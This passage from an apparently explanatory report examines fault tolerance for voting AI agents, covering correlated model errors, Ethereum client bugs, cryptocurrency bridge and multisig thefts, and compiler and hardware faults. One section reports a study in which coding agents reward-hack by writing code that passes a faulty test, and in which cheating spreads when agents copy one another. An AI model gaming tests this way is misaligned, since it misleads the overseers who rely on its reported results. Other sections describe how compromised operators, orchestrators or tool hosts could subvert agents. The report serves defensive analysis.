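Ron and colleagues consider their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The result is good evidence that voting protects against one supplier's careless work, but much weaker evidence that it protects against a mistake that all suppliers tend to make. They also studied only one specification, with one program from each configuration.

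Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader study, with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. They calculated how much reliability a majority vote would gain if failures were independent, then measured how much of that gain real votes achieved. Votes among five programs achieved 44% of it, raising average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

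The groups of five from a single model nevertheless had the highest absolute reliability, 0.94, probably because the strongest models had more programs that passed the initial tests and so filled more of these groups. A company that adds a weaker agent for variety can reduce overall reliability if the agent's additional errors outweigh the benefit of having more independent errors.

### Shared errors in language models

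The payment agents give verdicts rather than write programs, so evidence about models' answers is closer to their case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If this pattern continues, replacing the payment agents with more accurate ones will reduce their errors but make the remaining errors overlap more.

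A supplier's name can also be a poor guide to whether models will make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

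Pr(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the probability that both agents fail if their errors are independent. For two payment agents that each approve 1% of false invoices, it is one in 10,000. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in models' written answers, at which both agents would approve about 26 false invoices in 10,000. This figure is only a rough guide, because the models in the study had error rates much higher than 1%, and rarer errors may overlap differently. Still, the assumption in the calculation at the start is not pessimistic, since sharing a tenth of all errors corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1.

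Gorbett and colleagues also tested the common advice to pair models from different families, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the models accepted the same false claim almost as often as before (8.9% of the time instead of 9.8%). With another type, they did so slightly more often than before. Error rates were high, so a large part of the overlap came from the first term of the formula, which doesn't depend on the correlation. At an error rate of 1%, nearly all of the overlap comes from the second term, so mixing families should help the payment company more than it helped in this study.

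### Why pairs are not enough

Correlations between pairs of agents do not measure how often three or more fail together. Suppose there are two groups of three agents, and each agent answers four questions.

| Question | Wrong in group X | Wrong in group Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both groups, each agent is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the correlation between any two agents is zero. But all three agents are wrong together on one question in group Y and on none in group X. A majority vote gives the wrong answer three times in group X and once in group Y. Someone who knew only the individual error rates and the pairwise correlations could not tell the groups apart.

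Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, restates a known mathematical result: for three or more models, individual error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them are wrong. Chen measured that rate for 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The statistical model's prediction matched the data for groups of two, but was increasingly too low as the groups grew.

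The reason is much the same as in the payment example. If there are questions that every model gets wrong, the all-wrong rate cannot fall below their share of all questions. In the standard model, the rate instead falls towards zero as more models join the group. Chen shows that a calculation with a shared cause, of the same form as the one for the invoices, also has a lower limit above zero.

With only 17 such problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key, or a grading program that could not read a correct answer, would also look like a failure of all 67 models. But the result recurs in competitive programming, where 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63 problems.

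Whether models all fail on the same question depends heavily on its format. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. They all failed on ten questions when they had to write the answer, but on essentially none when the same questions were multiple-choice. With options to choose from, at least one model in a large group will often guess right. An invoice check offers only "sign" or "refuse", so one of four agents may refuse a false invoice by luck, but a single refusal does not stop the payment.

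When every agent is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can produce a correct one. When only the majority is wrong, more careful methods than voting can sometimes recover the right answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the points where the agents' reasoning diverges and has another model compare the evidence for each branch. In tests with small models, it was about three percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The method works only if at least one agent has reasoned correctly.

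Chen's data also support using different models if they are about equally good. Three different models of similar quality beat three attempts by the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average, and were ahead in all 60 splits of the data. But when Chen combined three of fifteen models regardless of quality, their majority vote on a hard test scored ten points lower on average than the best of the three.

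Diversity therefore helps, but less than a calculation that assumes independence predicts. How much it helps depends on what the agents still have in common. Ghanem lists six things that AI systems can share: training data, model ancestry, a vendor's training methods, tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard against which they check. Using different vendors removes the shared training methods and perhaps some of the shared ancestry. The payment agents may also all consult the same delivery records. If they do, and a clerk enters a delivery that never arrived, even four excellent agents from unrelated suppliers will approve the invoice.

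### A shared bug on Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain whose members, called validators, propose blocks of transactions and vote on them. A block becomes final, meaning the network treats it as irreversible, once validators with two-thirds of the voting weight have supported it. Each validator runs a program called a client. Separate teams have written several clients to the same specification, so the network is in effect a large N-version system.

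On 4 December 2025, nearly all computers running one of these clients, Prysm, had problems at the same time. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, some computers on the network had apparently fallen behind and were sending votes that referred to an older block. To check such a vote, Prysm rebuilt the state of the blockchain from that earlier point, which takes a lot of computation. Some machines tried to do this more than 700 times at once for the same point and ran out of resources. The faulty code had run on test networks for a month, but the votes that triggered the fault had not occurred there.

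Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and the share of validators taking part fell to 75%. Validators lost about 382 ETH (Ethereum's currency) in rewards. The developers soon found that an existing setting in the program avoided the problem, and most users who switched it on recovered immediately. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) reports that the network continued to finalise blocks throughout.

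This outcome depended on Prysm's share of the network. If Prysm had run more than one-third of it, the remaining validators would have fallen short of the two-thirds they needed, and Ethereum would have stopped finalising blocks until enough Prysm users recovered. A faulty client with more than two-thirds could, in the worst case, finalise an invalid chain. The December bug would probably not have done so even with that share, because it only slowed Prysm down, but a bug that made Prysm accept invalid blocks could have. Having thousands of validators does not prevent either failure if they all run the same faulty program.

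The incident may have left the network more exposed. About a week later, another client, Lighthouse, may have run more than 56% of it. Prysm's developers link that share to the incident and call it dangerously close to two-thirds. The share was already well above one-third, so a similar bug in Lighthouse could have halted finality.

Separately written clients can also fail together. In May 2023, Ethereum twice briefly stopped finalising blocks, and participation fell as low as 30.7%. The Prysm client ran only about a third of the network, so it could not have caused this drop alone. Developers found that Prysm and another client, Teku, both struggled with the same kind of outdated vote. The Lighthouse client discarded these votes and kept running, though this design choice might have served the network worse if the blockchain had really split.

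Even a safeguard can be a common cause of failure. When many blocks go missing, Ethereum's clients automatically stop buying ready-made blocks from outside builders and assemble their own. In December 2025, according to Data Always, this cut off the builders that had supplied about 90% of blocks, although they had nothing to do with the bug behind the missing blocks.

### When one agent's failure spreads

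Every affected Prysm machine had the bug before the trouble began. Failures can also spread, when one faulty member's messages cause others to fail. The classical theory allows a Byzantine member to send any message, but it assumes that these messages don't make correct members faulty. That assumption doesn't hold for language models, because whatever a model reads can change what it does next.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass it. The instructions told the agent not to treat test inputs specially and to report a task it could not complete. An agent could act honestly by submitting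 correct code and failing or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In a later experiment, teams shared a file that listed each member's earlier code and marked it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

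Some of the cheating in the same experiments had a shared cause. In the teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the file was empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in every team member's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and no such sentence. Removing the sentence would lead fewer agents to cheat without an example, but it would not stop agents from copying a cheat that appeared anyway.

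Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The agents may have treated acceptance as permission, but the file also showed them working code, which remains there even when the cheat is labeled "rejected". Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the file, and 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

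The models differed widely in how they responded to an accepted cheat. With no cheat in the file, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17%. A single accepted cheat raised these rates to 86% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. A mixed group could therefore contain agents that resist a bad example, though testing each agent alone might not identify them.

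Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, with no warnings, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The planted agent cannot have caused most of the early cheating, because only about six of the 191 live agents in each network, or 3%, could have seen its code in the first round. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that agents sometimes cheat after seeing honest teammates fail the test. On the second problem, no agent in any network cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

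Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems with a faulty test, and ran most of the agents on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The percentages therefore do not carry over to invoices. Even the weaker effects would matter for a fault threshold, though. Suppose one of four payment agents has gone wrong, and each of the other three follows with the 58% probability measured for GPT-5.6 Terra. If they decide independently, there is a 93% chance that at least one will follow, which would exceed a threshold of one. At the same model's 17% rate without a bad example, the chance would be 43%.

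The company can limit spread by controlling what its agents see of one another's work. It could use a protocol to hide each verdict until all four agents have decided. This would not help if the agents learn from a record of past approvals, and Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected work from such a record stops the copying. Handing the work to a new agent with only the first agent's notes may help. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

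## Compromised operators

An operator, a person or organisation that runs agents, is compromised when someone uses its powers against the system. The attacker may be a thief with stolen passwords, a fraudster who has misled an honest employee, or the operator itself. Any of them can deliberately make several agents fail, as shared bugs and copied mistakes do by accident.

One operator may control several payment agents, each with its own vote. Suppose a contractor hosts three of the invoice company's four agents. Anyone who breaks into the contractor's hosting account gains three signing keys, which is a full quorum, and can pay any invoice. The protocol's guarantee holds after an operator is compromised only if that operator controls no more than *f* agents, where *f* is the number of faulty agents the protocol can tolerate. For the invoice company, *f* is 1, so each of the four agents needs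 a separate operator.

An operator can also have powers that no member has. The company's system administrator runs no agent and has no vote, but can add a key to the payment program's list, lower the quorum from three to one, or install a different payment program. The protocol has to allow such changes, or the company could not replace an agent whose key had leaked or whose supplier had gone bankrupt. Many systems protect these changes with a separate vote that has its own quorum. An attacker can then collect enough signatures either to make a payment or to change the rules, and will choose whichever is easier.

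Signatures are little help against a compromised operator. If the cryptography is sound, a signature that the payment program verifies with a public key shows that someone applied the matching private key to exactly that message. It does not show who used the key, what they thought they were signing, or whether the message is true.

Between April and June 2026, attackers used valid signatures to take more than $600 million from three cryptocurrency projects. The signers were people and conventional programs, not AI agents, but the cases are relevant because software enforced each project's quorum rule exactly.

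### The KelpDAO theft

Kelp DAO issues a token called rsETH, which holders can move between blockchains over a bridge. A blockchain has no built-in way to detect what happens on another, so a bridge needs someone to report it. To move rsETH to Ethereum, a holder gives it up on another blockchain. A message then goes to a contract, which is a program stored on Ethereum, and the contract releases the same amount from a reserve.

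Kelp's bridge sent these messages over the LayerZero protocol. Services called verifiers watch the sending blockchain and sign a statement that a message is genuine, and each application chooses which verifiers must sign. Kelp's bridge required only one verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, the company behind the protocol. The bridge had required two until its owner changed the setting, according to the incident report LayerZero (2026) published on 18 May.

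A verifier learns what has happened on a blockchain by asking servers that hold a copy of it. LayerZero Labs ran some of these servers itself and also used an outside provider. On 6 March, a developer who helped maintain the company's own servers copied a code repository that an attacker had prepared. This installed two backdoors on the developer's Mac, which its security software did not detect.

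The attacker used the backdoors to copy session keys, which a service issues after login so that users don't have to log in again for every request. LayerZero required multi-factor authentication on its cloud accounts, but a stolen session key comes from a login that has already passed that check.

From 30 March, the attacker used the keys to explore LayerZero's cloud systems. Between 16 and 18 April, they injected code into the memory of the running program on two of the servers that report blockchain state. The servers could then give the verifier false answers while still giving correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools.

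At 16:30 UTC on 18 April, the attacker flooded the outside provider, which they did not control, with traffic. LayerZero's software switched to the servers that still responded, both of which the attacker had altered. The verifier then signed a message about a transfer that had never happened, and at 17:35 the contract on Ethereum released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, two security firms that LayerZero hired, attribute the attack to North Korea with high confidence.

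The switch to the remaining servers was meant to keep the verifier working when a data source failed. A verifier that stopped signing whenever its outside source stopped responding would have delayed legitimate transfers, but it would also have blocked this fraudulent one.

LayerZero's report lists five layers of protection and who was responsible for each:

| Layer | Responsible | Result on 18 April |
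|---|---|---|
| Number of required verifiers | Kelp | Failed, because only one had to sign |
| Waiting until the sending blockchain has settled | LayerZero Labs | Worked, but on an invented event |
| Custody of the signing keys | LayerZero Labs | Held |
| Protection of the data the verifier reads | LayerZero Labs | Failed |
| Signature check on the blockchain | The contract | Held |

The attacker never had the signing keys, and the contract received a real signature from the right verifier. LayerZero concludes that the protocol itself did not fail. This is true, but only because the protocol's guarantee depended on an honest report from the verifier, whose design assumed that its data servers were honest.

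### The dispute over blame

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), issued the day after the theft, blamed Kelp. LayerZero wrote that it had recommended using several verifiers, that Kelp had chosen to use only one, and that the protocol had "functioned exactly as intended".

Kelp replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default. According to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, Kelp published screenshots in which an apparent LayerZero employee approved the setup. Kelp also cited public data on 2,665 active application contracts, of which about 47% required one verifier, 45% required two and about 5% required three or more. In a 20 April statement reported by Unchained, Kelp wrote that its discussions with LayerZero, which began in January 2024, had never produced a specific recommendation to change the setting.

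According to Bloomingbit, LayerZero answered that Kelp had started with several verifiers and had manually cut the number to one. Both companies may be right about the history, since Kelp could have moved from two verifiers to one and also found the single-verifier setup in LayerZero's examples. Kelp's choice is hard to call unusual given the 47% figure, though that does not make it safe.

Kelp also complained that the break-in happened entirely within LayerZero's systems and that LayerZero's monitoring missed it. Kelp added that the verifier had signed two more forged transactions, worth over $100 million, which failed only because Kelp had paused its contracts. LayerZero says in its May report that no other transactions were compromised, which may mean only that no others succeeded.

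On 8 May, LayerZero (2026) apologised for its communication and wrote that "we made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. It admitted that it had not monitored what the verifier was protecting. According to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026), LayerZero had previously resisted this point.

LayerZero's verifier now checks an application's settings and signs only if the application also requires another verifier. It also requires several independent data sources to agree. The protocol has not changed, so an application can still rely on a single verifier run by someone else. The protocol did not require Kelp to change the one setting, or LayerZero to refuse to sign, though either step would have prevented the theft.

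Even if Kelp had required two verifiers, an attacker who could change its settings could have bypassed the second. An account called the delegate controls each application's settings, and Kelp's delegate requires only one private key rather than several people's signatures. A thief with that key could have lowered the number of required verifiers before forging a message. There is no sign that this happened, but LayerZero now advises applications to require several signers for changes to their settings.

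### Deceived signers and copied keys

At Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain, five people on a Security Council could change the exchange's settings and appoint its administrator. Each change needed only two of their signatures and took effect immediately.

The attack began with about six months of deception, according to The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026). People posing as a trading firm met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries, discussed strategies with them for months, and deposited $1 million in the exchange. One contributor may have infected a device by copying the firm's code, and another by installing its test app. It is less clear how the attackers then reached the council, but BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) attributes the crucial signatures to phishing or misleading signing requests.

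A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds. The attackers avoided this limit by using the durable nonce, a legitimate feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. By 23 March they apparently had two council members' signatures. Drift changed the council's membership on 27 March, which cancelled those signatures, but by 30 March the attackers had enough again. On 1 April they submitted two prepared transactions within seconds of each other and took over the administrator's powers.

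As administrators, the attackers used the role's intended powers to make a worthless token of their own acceptable as collateral, set its price through a data feed they controlled, and raise withdrawal limits. They then deposited the token and borrowed real assets against it, in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. BlockSec estimated the loss at $285 million, and Drift (2026) later put it at $295.4 million. At least 20 other projects reported losses or disruption, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026). BlockSec found no stolen keys and no bug in Drift's contracts.

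Humanity Protocol lost about $36 million on 8 and 9 June because one developer's computer held enough keys to form two quorums. Malware gave the attacker full access to the computer, which held backups of seven private keys left there by accident during a launch about a year earlier. The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* summarises the project's forensic report.

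Three of the keys were among the six owner keys of the account that controlled Humanity's bridge on Ethereum. The attacker used them to replace the bridge with a malicious version, which released 141 million of the project's tokens. Three others controlled the token on another blockchain, BNB Smart Chain, where the attacker created 300 million new tokens. The seventh gave access to a wallet that held another 6 million. On each blockchain, the transactions looked as if three key holders had agreed, because software that counts signatures cannot detect that all three keys came from the same disk.

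### Would more signers have been enough?

In Kelp's case, a second verifier with its own staff and data servers would probably have stopped the theft. Separate machines alone would not have been enough, because the attacker used one developer's session keys to reach both of LayerZero's altered servers, which ran in separate clusters in separate regions.

Humanity's bridge required a quorum of three keys, and a developer's machine held three, so an attacker had to compromise only that machine. A quorum of four would have protected the bridge, but only because the machine happened to hold just three keys. The protection a quorum gives depends on how many separate people or machines an attacker has to compromise to collect it.

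Blockaid's *$285M Gone* (2026) notes that four of the five members of Drift's council were new after the change of 27 March, yet the attackers had two approvals again within three days. A higher quorum would have made their task harder. If each member independently had a 20% chance of approving a cleverly disguised request, the chance of at least two approvals from the five members would be 26%, and the chance of at least three would be 6%.

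The higher quorum also slows legitimate changes. If each member is reachable 70% of the time, a council that needs two signatures can act immediately 97% of the time, compared with 84% for one that needs three. Blockaid describes how such delays push projects towards low quorums or emergency overrides, which weaken the protection. The 6% figure is also optimistic, because the attackers had spent months gaining the trust of Drift's contributors as a group, so the members' mistakes were probably not independent.

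Blockaid sells a different remedy, an automatic signer that simulates each transaction and refuses any that breaks the customer's policy. One policy would reject a transfer of administrator powers to an unknown address. This seems better suited to Drift's problem than a third human signer, because the program checks what the transaction would do rather than how someone has described it. But anyone who can edit the policy or use Blockaid's override is another operator an attacker could target.

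### Hardware keys and formal models

A hardware key is a device that signs messages without revealing the private key, so malware on the owner's computer cannot copy it. Humanity would probably have been safe if all its owners had used hardware keys and kept no backups on a computer. Hardware keys would have made no difference at Kelp, because LayerZero's signing keys never leaked, and would have helped little at Drift, because its council members signed the harmful transactions themselves.

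A hardware key does not control what its owner signs, even when there is no attacker. In its May apology, LayerZero disclosed that one of its administrative key holders had mistakenly used the company's hardware wallet for a personal trade about three and a half years earlier. LayerZero removed the signer and replaced the wallets. Drift now plans to give its signers dedicated devices and to add a delay before sensitive changes take effect. The delay would leave time to catch a deception that had already fooled the signers.

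Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) argues for a formal model of the whole deployment. Such a model lists every party the system relies on, every property the system should have, and what happens to those properties if a party is compromised. Kelp's auditors had read its contract code, but the number of verifiers was set outside that code. A model that included the verifier would have shown that compromising it could release the entire $1.07 billion reserve.

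This argument is partly convincing, because the weakness was simple enough that anyone who worked through the list would have found it. However, the bridge once required two verifiers, so a model made then would not have shown the weakness, and Kelp would have had to repeat the analysis when it changed the setting. The owner also has to act on the result. If LayerZero did recommend several verifiers, as it maintains, Kelp already had the most important conclusion and did not act on it.

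A model also covers only the failures that its makers think of. Runtime Verification's article describes the reserve as sitting "behind a single key", but the key was safe and the data servers were the weak point. A model in which the verifier could fail only through a stolen key would have encouraged Kelp to ask for better key storage, which would not have stopped the theft. Runtime Verification, which sells such models, acknowledges that formal modelling "doesn't guarantee safety".

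### Who operates an AI agent?

An AI agent usually has several operators, and they may not know one another. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, writes its instructions, decides what it can access, and often holds its signing key. If the deployer of an invoice agent adds an instruction to approve everything from a certain contractor, the agent keeps the same key and agent card. The other agents cannot see the change, because A2A hides an agent's instructions from them.

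An orchestrator is the program that assigns tasks and starts, stops or replaces agents, and whoever runs it is also an operator. Because language models' answers are partly random, this operator can abuse its position by repeating a request. Suppose an agent wrongly approves 1% of false invoices, independently on each attempt. If the orchestrator submits the same false invoice 100 times, there is a 63% chance that the agent approves it at least once. The orchestrator can then keep the signed approval and discard the refusals, without tampering with the agent, its model or its key.

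A tool host runs the servers through which an agent reads data or takes actions. An attacker who controlled the server for the invoice agents' delivery records could give false records to all four agents and correct ones to the company's auditors, much as the altered data servers in the Kelp theft gave correct answers to LayerZero's monitoring tools. A tool host that uses MCP can also steer the agents through its tool descriptions, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

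The model supplier trains the language model and often also runs it on its own machines, where it receives the agents' requests. The supplier can then retrain the model, add hidden instructions or send requests to a different model, any of which may change how every customer's agents behave. The agents' messages would still have the right format and valid signatures. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines is safe from such later changes, but not from anything the supplier trained into the model beforehand.

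For the invoice company, the number of agents per supplier matters more than the number of software firms. If four firms built the four agents on one supplier's hosted model, *w* for that supplier would be four, and the supplier could get any invoice paid. If two suppliers each hosted the model for two agents, neither could reach the quorum of three alone, but either could exceed the fault threshold of one. That supplier would then need only one mistaken approval from the other two agents to get an invoice paid.

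An honest supplier can still pose this risk, because someone else may take it over. In February 2025, a North Korean group attacked Safe{Wallet}, which makes software for accounts with several signers, and through it stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. LayerZero's report links the same group, with medium confidence, to the Kelp attack. Central control also has a benefit, because a model supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can repair all the agents using its hosted model at once.

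### The supplier's influence in court

The US government has formally treated a model supplier's influence as a security risk. Its dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

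It did so under two laws, which led to two court cases. Anthropic (2026) challenges the designation under section 4713 in its appeal brief, while a separate designation under section 3252 went before a court in California. Lawfare explains that section 4713 can exclude a supplier from potentially all federal contracts, whereas section 3252 covers only the department's own.

On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. According to Notice & Comment, the judges had asked at the May hearing whether the "black box" nature of the models justified the designation. The question is relevant to any customer,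 because a customer who cannot inspect a model has little way to find out whether its supplier has changed it.

Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the same hearing that a government dissatisfied with the model could simply not buy it. This argument is about whether the designation went too far, not whether a supplier can influence its models. Declining to buy a model also protects a customer less in a multi-agent system, where the customer may still depend on that model through its contractors or their tools.

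The California court had ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in August, as Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. It found that the designation under section 3252 violated Anthropic's right to free speech, because the government was retaliating for the company's public comments about safe uses of Claude. The two courts reached opposite results under different laws, but their findings are compatible, because a supplier may have power over its customers' agents even if the government had an unlawful motive for acting against it.

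In California, the government took a narrower position than a general fear of the supplier's influence would suggest. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists several such statements its lawyers made to the court, including that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. Software written by a model can carry the model supplier's influence into the finished system, although people can at least review the code before they install it.

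On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The majority's concern about influence would apply to any company that can change a model while customers are using it. If the invoice company moved all four agents to another such supplier, that supplier would have the same power. If each agent had a different supplier, no supplier would control more agents than the fault threshold allows, as long as no single company controls the tools, the orchestrator or the list of keys.

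## Faults below the protocol

Payment agents run on equipment that the protocol does not check, even if each agent has a different supplier and operator. Engineers build computer systems in layers, each relying on the one below. An agent's signing code relies on the compiler that turned it into machine instructions, the operating system that runs it and the processor that executes those instructions. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), a translation of a 2012 paper, compares security functions on a vulnerable operating system to castles built on sand. The protocol also relies on clocks, a network and the difficulty of the mathematical problem behind its signatures.

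A fault in a lower layer can break a protocol's guarantee even when every agent's program follows the rules. The damage depends largely on how many agents the fault affects. A bad processor usually affects one agent, which can count as one of the *f* faulty agents that a Byzantine protocol tolerates, but a broken signature scheme can affect every agent at once.

### Processors that compute wrong results

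Most software assumes that a processor either works or fails visibly, for example by crashing. In silent data corruption, the processor returns a wrong result with no sign of an error. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) traces missing database rows to such a fault. A simple calculation had wrongly returned 0, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*.

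*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres can silently corrupt data because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven hardware platforms, and the true rates may be higher because Google's own tests also miss some defects. Meta (2025) likewise reports about one silent fault per thousand devices.

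A defective chip gives wrong results repeatedly, but not every time. The median defective processor in Google's tests produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. For defective AI chips doing real training work, the figure was about one every 45 days.

Suppose each of the four payment agents runs on its own processor, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of such a defect. The chance that at least one agent has a defective processor is about 0.4%, but the chance that two or more do is about six in a million. A threshold of one therefore covers this fault well, provided the agents use separate machines. The payment program has no such protection, because it runs on a single processor.

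Higher layers catch many defective chips, but often late. On one Google platform, tests before use found only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Later tests found 29%, and crashes and other warning signs led engineers to 49%. Only checks that programmers had built into important services found the last 10%. One useful warning sign is repeated operating-system crashes concentrated on one core, a processing unit within the chip. Mitra and colleagues found that in over 70% of such cases, the core was also silently corrupting data.

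Language models make these errors harder to notice, because their answers vary even on working hardware. A program could look for impossible values, such as infinity, in a model's calculations, but this would catch few errors. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-centre AI chip running 63 small programs. Only 1.01% of the silent errors appeared as infinity or the special value "not a number".

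An error during training could reach every agent built on the model. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) estimates that a large training run has one silent corruption every one to two weeks. Meta describes how a corrupted value within the normal range can spread through a whole training cluster, with effects that may take weeks or months to appear. The harm it describes is usually wasted computing time rather than a model that is wrong in some particular way.

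Stored data is easier to protect. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and a later mismatch shows that the file has changed. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a NetApp study of 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months, in which checksums exposed more than 400,000 corruptions. The disk controller had missed about 30,000 of them, which turned up only in later scans. But a checksum does not reveal the error if a processor calculates a wrong amount and then stores it with a checksum that matches.

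### One signal, two readings

A broken electronic part can give different members conflicting values without any attacker or software error. Digital circuits represent 0 and 1 as low and high voltages. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) explains that a damaged part may send a voltage in between, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. Sending the signal to everyone over one shared wire does not prevent this, because each receiver has a slightly different cut-off between 0 and 1. A checksum may not reveal the fault either, because if some of its own bits are also ambiguous, two receivers can each accept a different message as valid.

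Driscoll later described a case from the space shuttle. In May 2008, during fuelling for mission STS-124, one of the four main flight computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with the rest, and during troubleshooting the last two disagreed with each other. All four computers were working. The fault was a cracked diode in a device that passed data to them.

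In the generals' problem, that device would be a disloyal commander and the computers would be four loyal lieutenants. The lieutenants can still agree on one value, but only after comparing what each received. The payment agents face a similar problem if they all read delivery records from one server. Comparing their records as well as their verdicts would show whether the server had given them different data, but not whether the data was true.

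### Trusting the compiler

Someone who has read every line of the payment program's source code has still not read the instructions the processor runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could add instructions that are not in the source code.

Thompson first changed a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second change that caused the compiler to insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then remove both from the source code. The altered compiler would turn this clean source into another altered compiler, so the secret password would survive without appearing in any source code.

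Attackers have used a simpler form of this method. In 2015, developers downloaded a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's software for building apps, from unofficial sites, and it added malicious code to the apps they built. According to emails disclosed in Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple, the attack affected more than 2,500 apps and 128 million users.

David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling can expose Thompson's trick. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, and uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean and compilation is deterministic, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. The method relies on the second compiler not containing the same trick.

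A tampered compiler at one of the payment company's suppliers would affect one agent. If all four suppliers used that compiler, an attacker could get all four signatures, even if the suppliers had written their programs separately and read each other's source code.

### Clocks and networks

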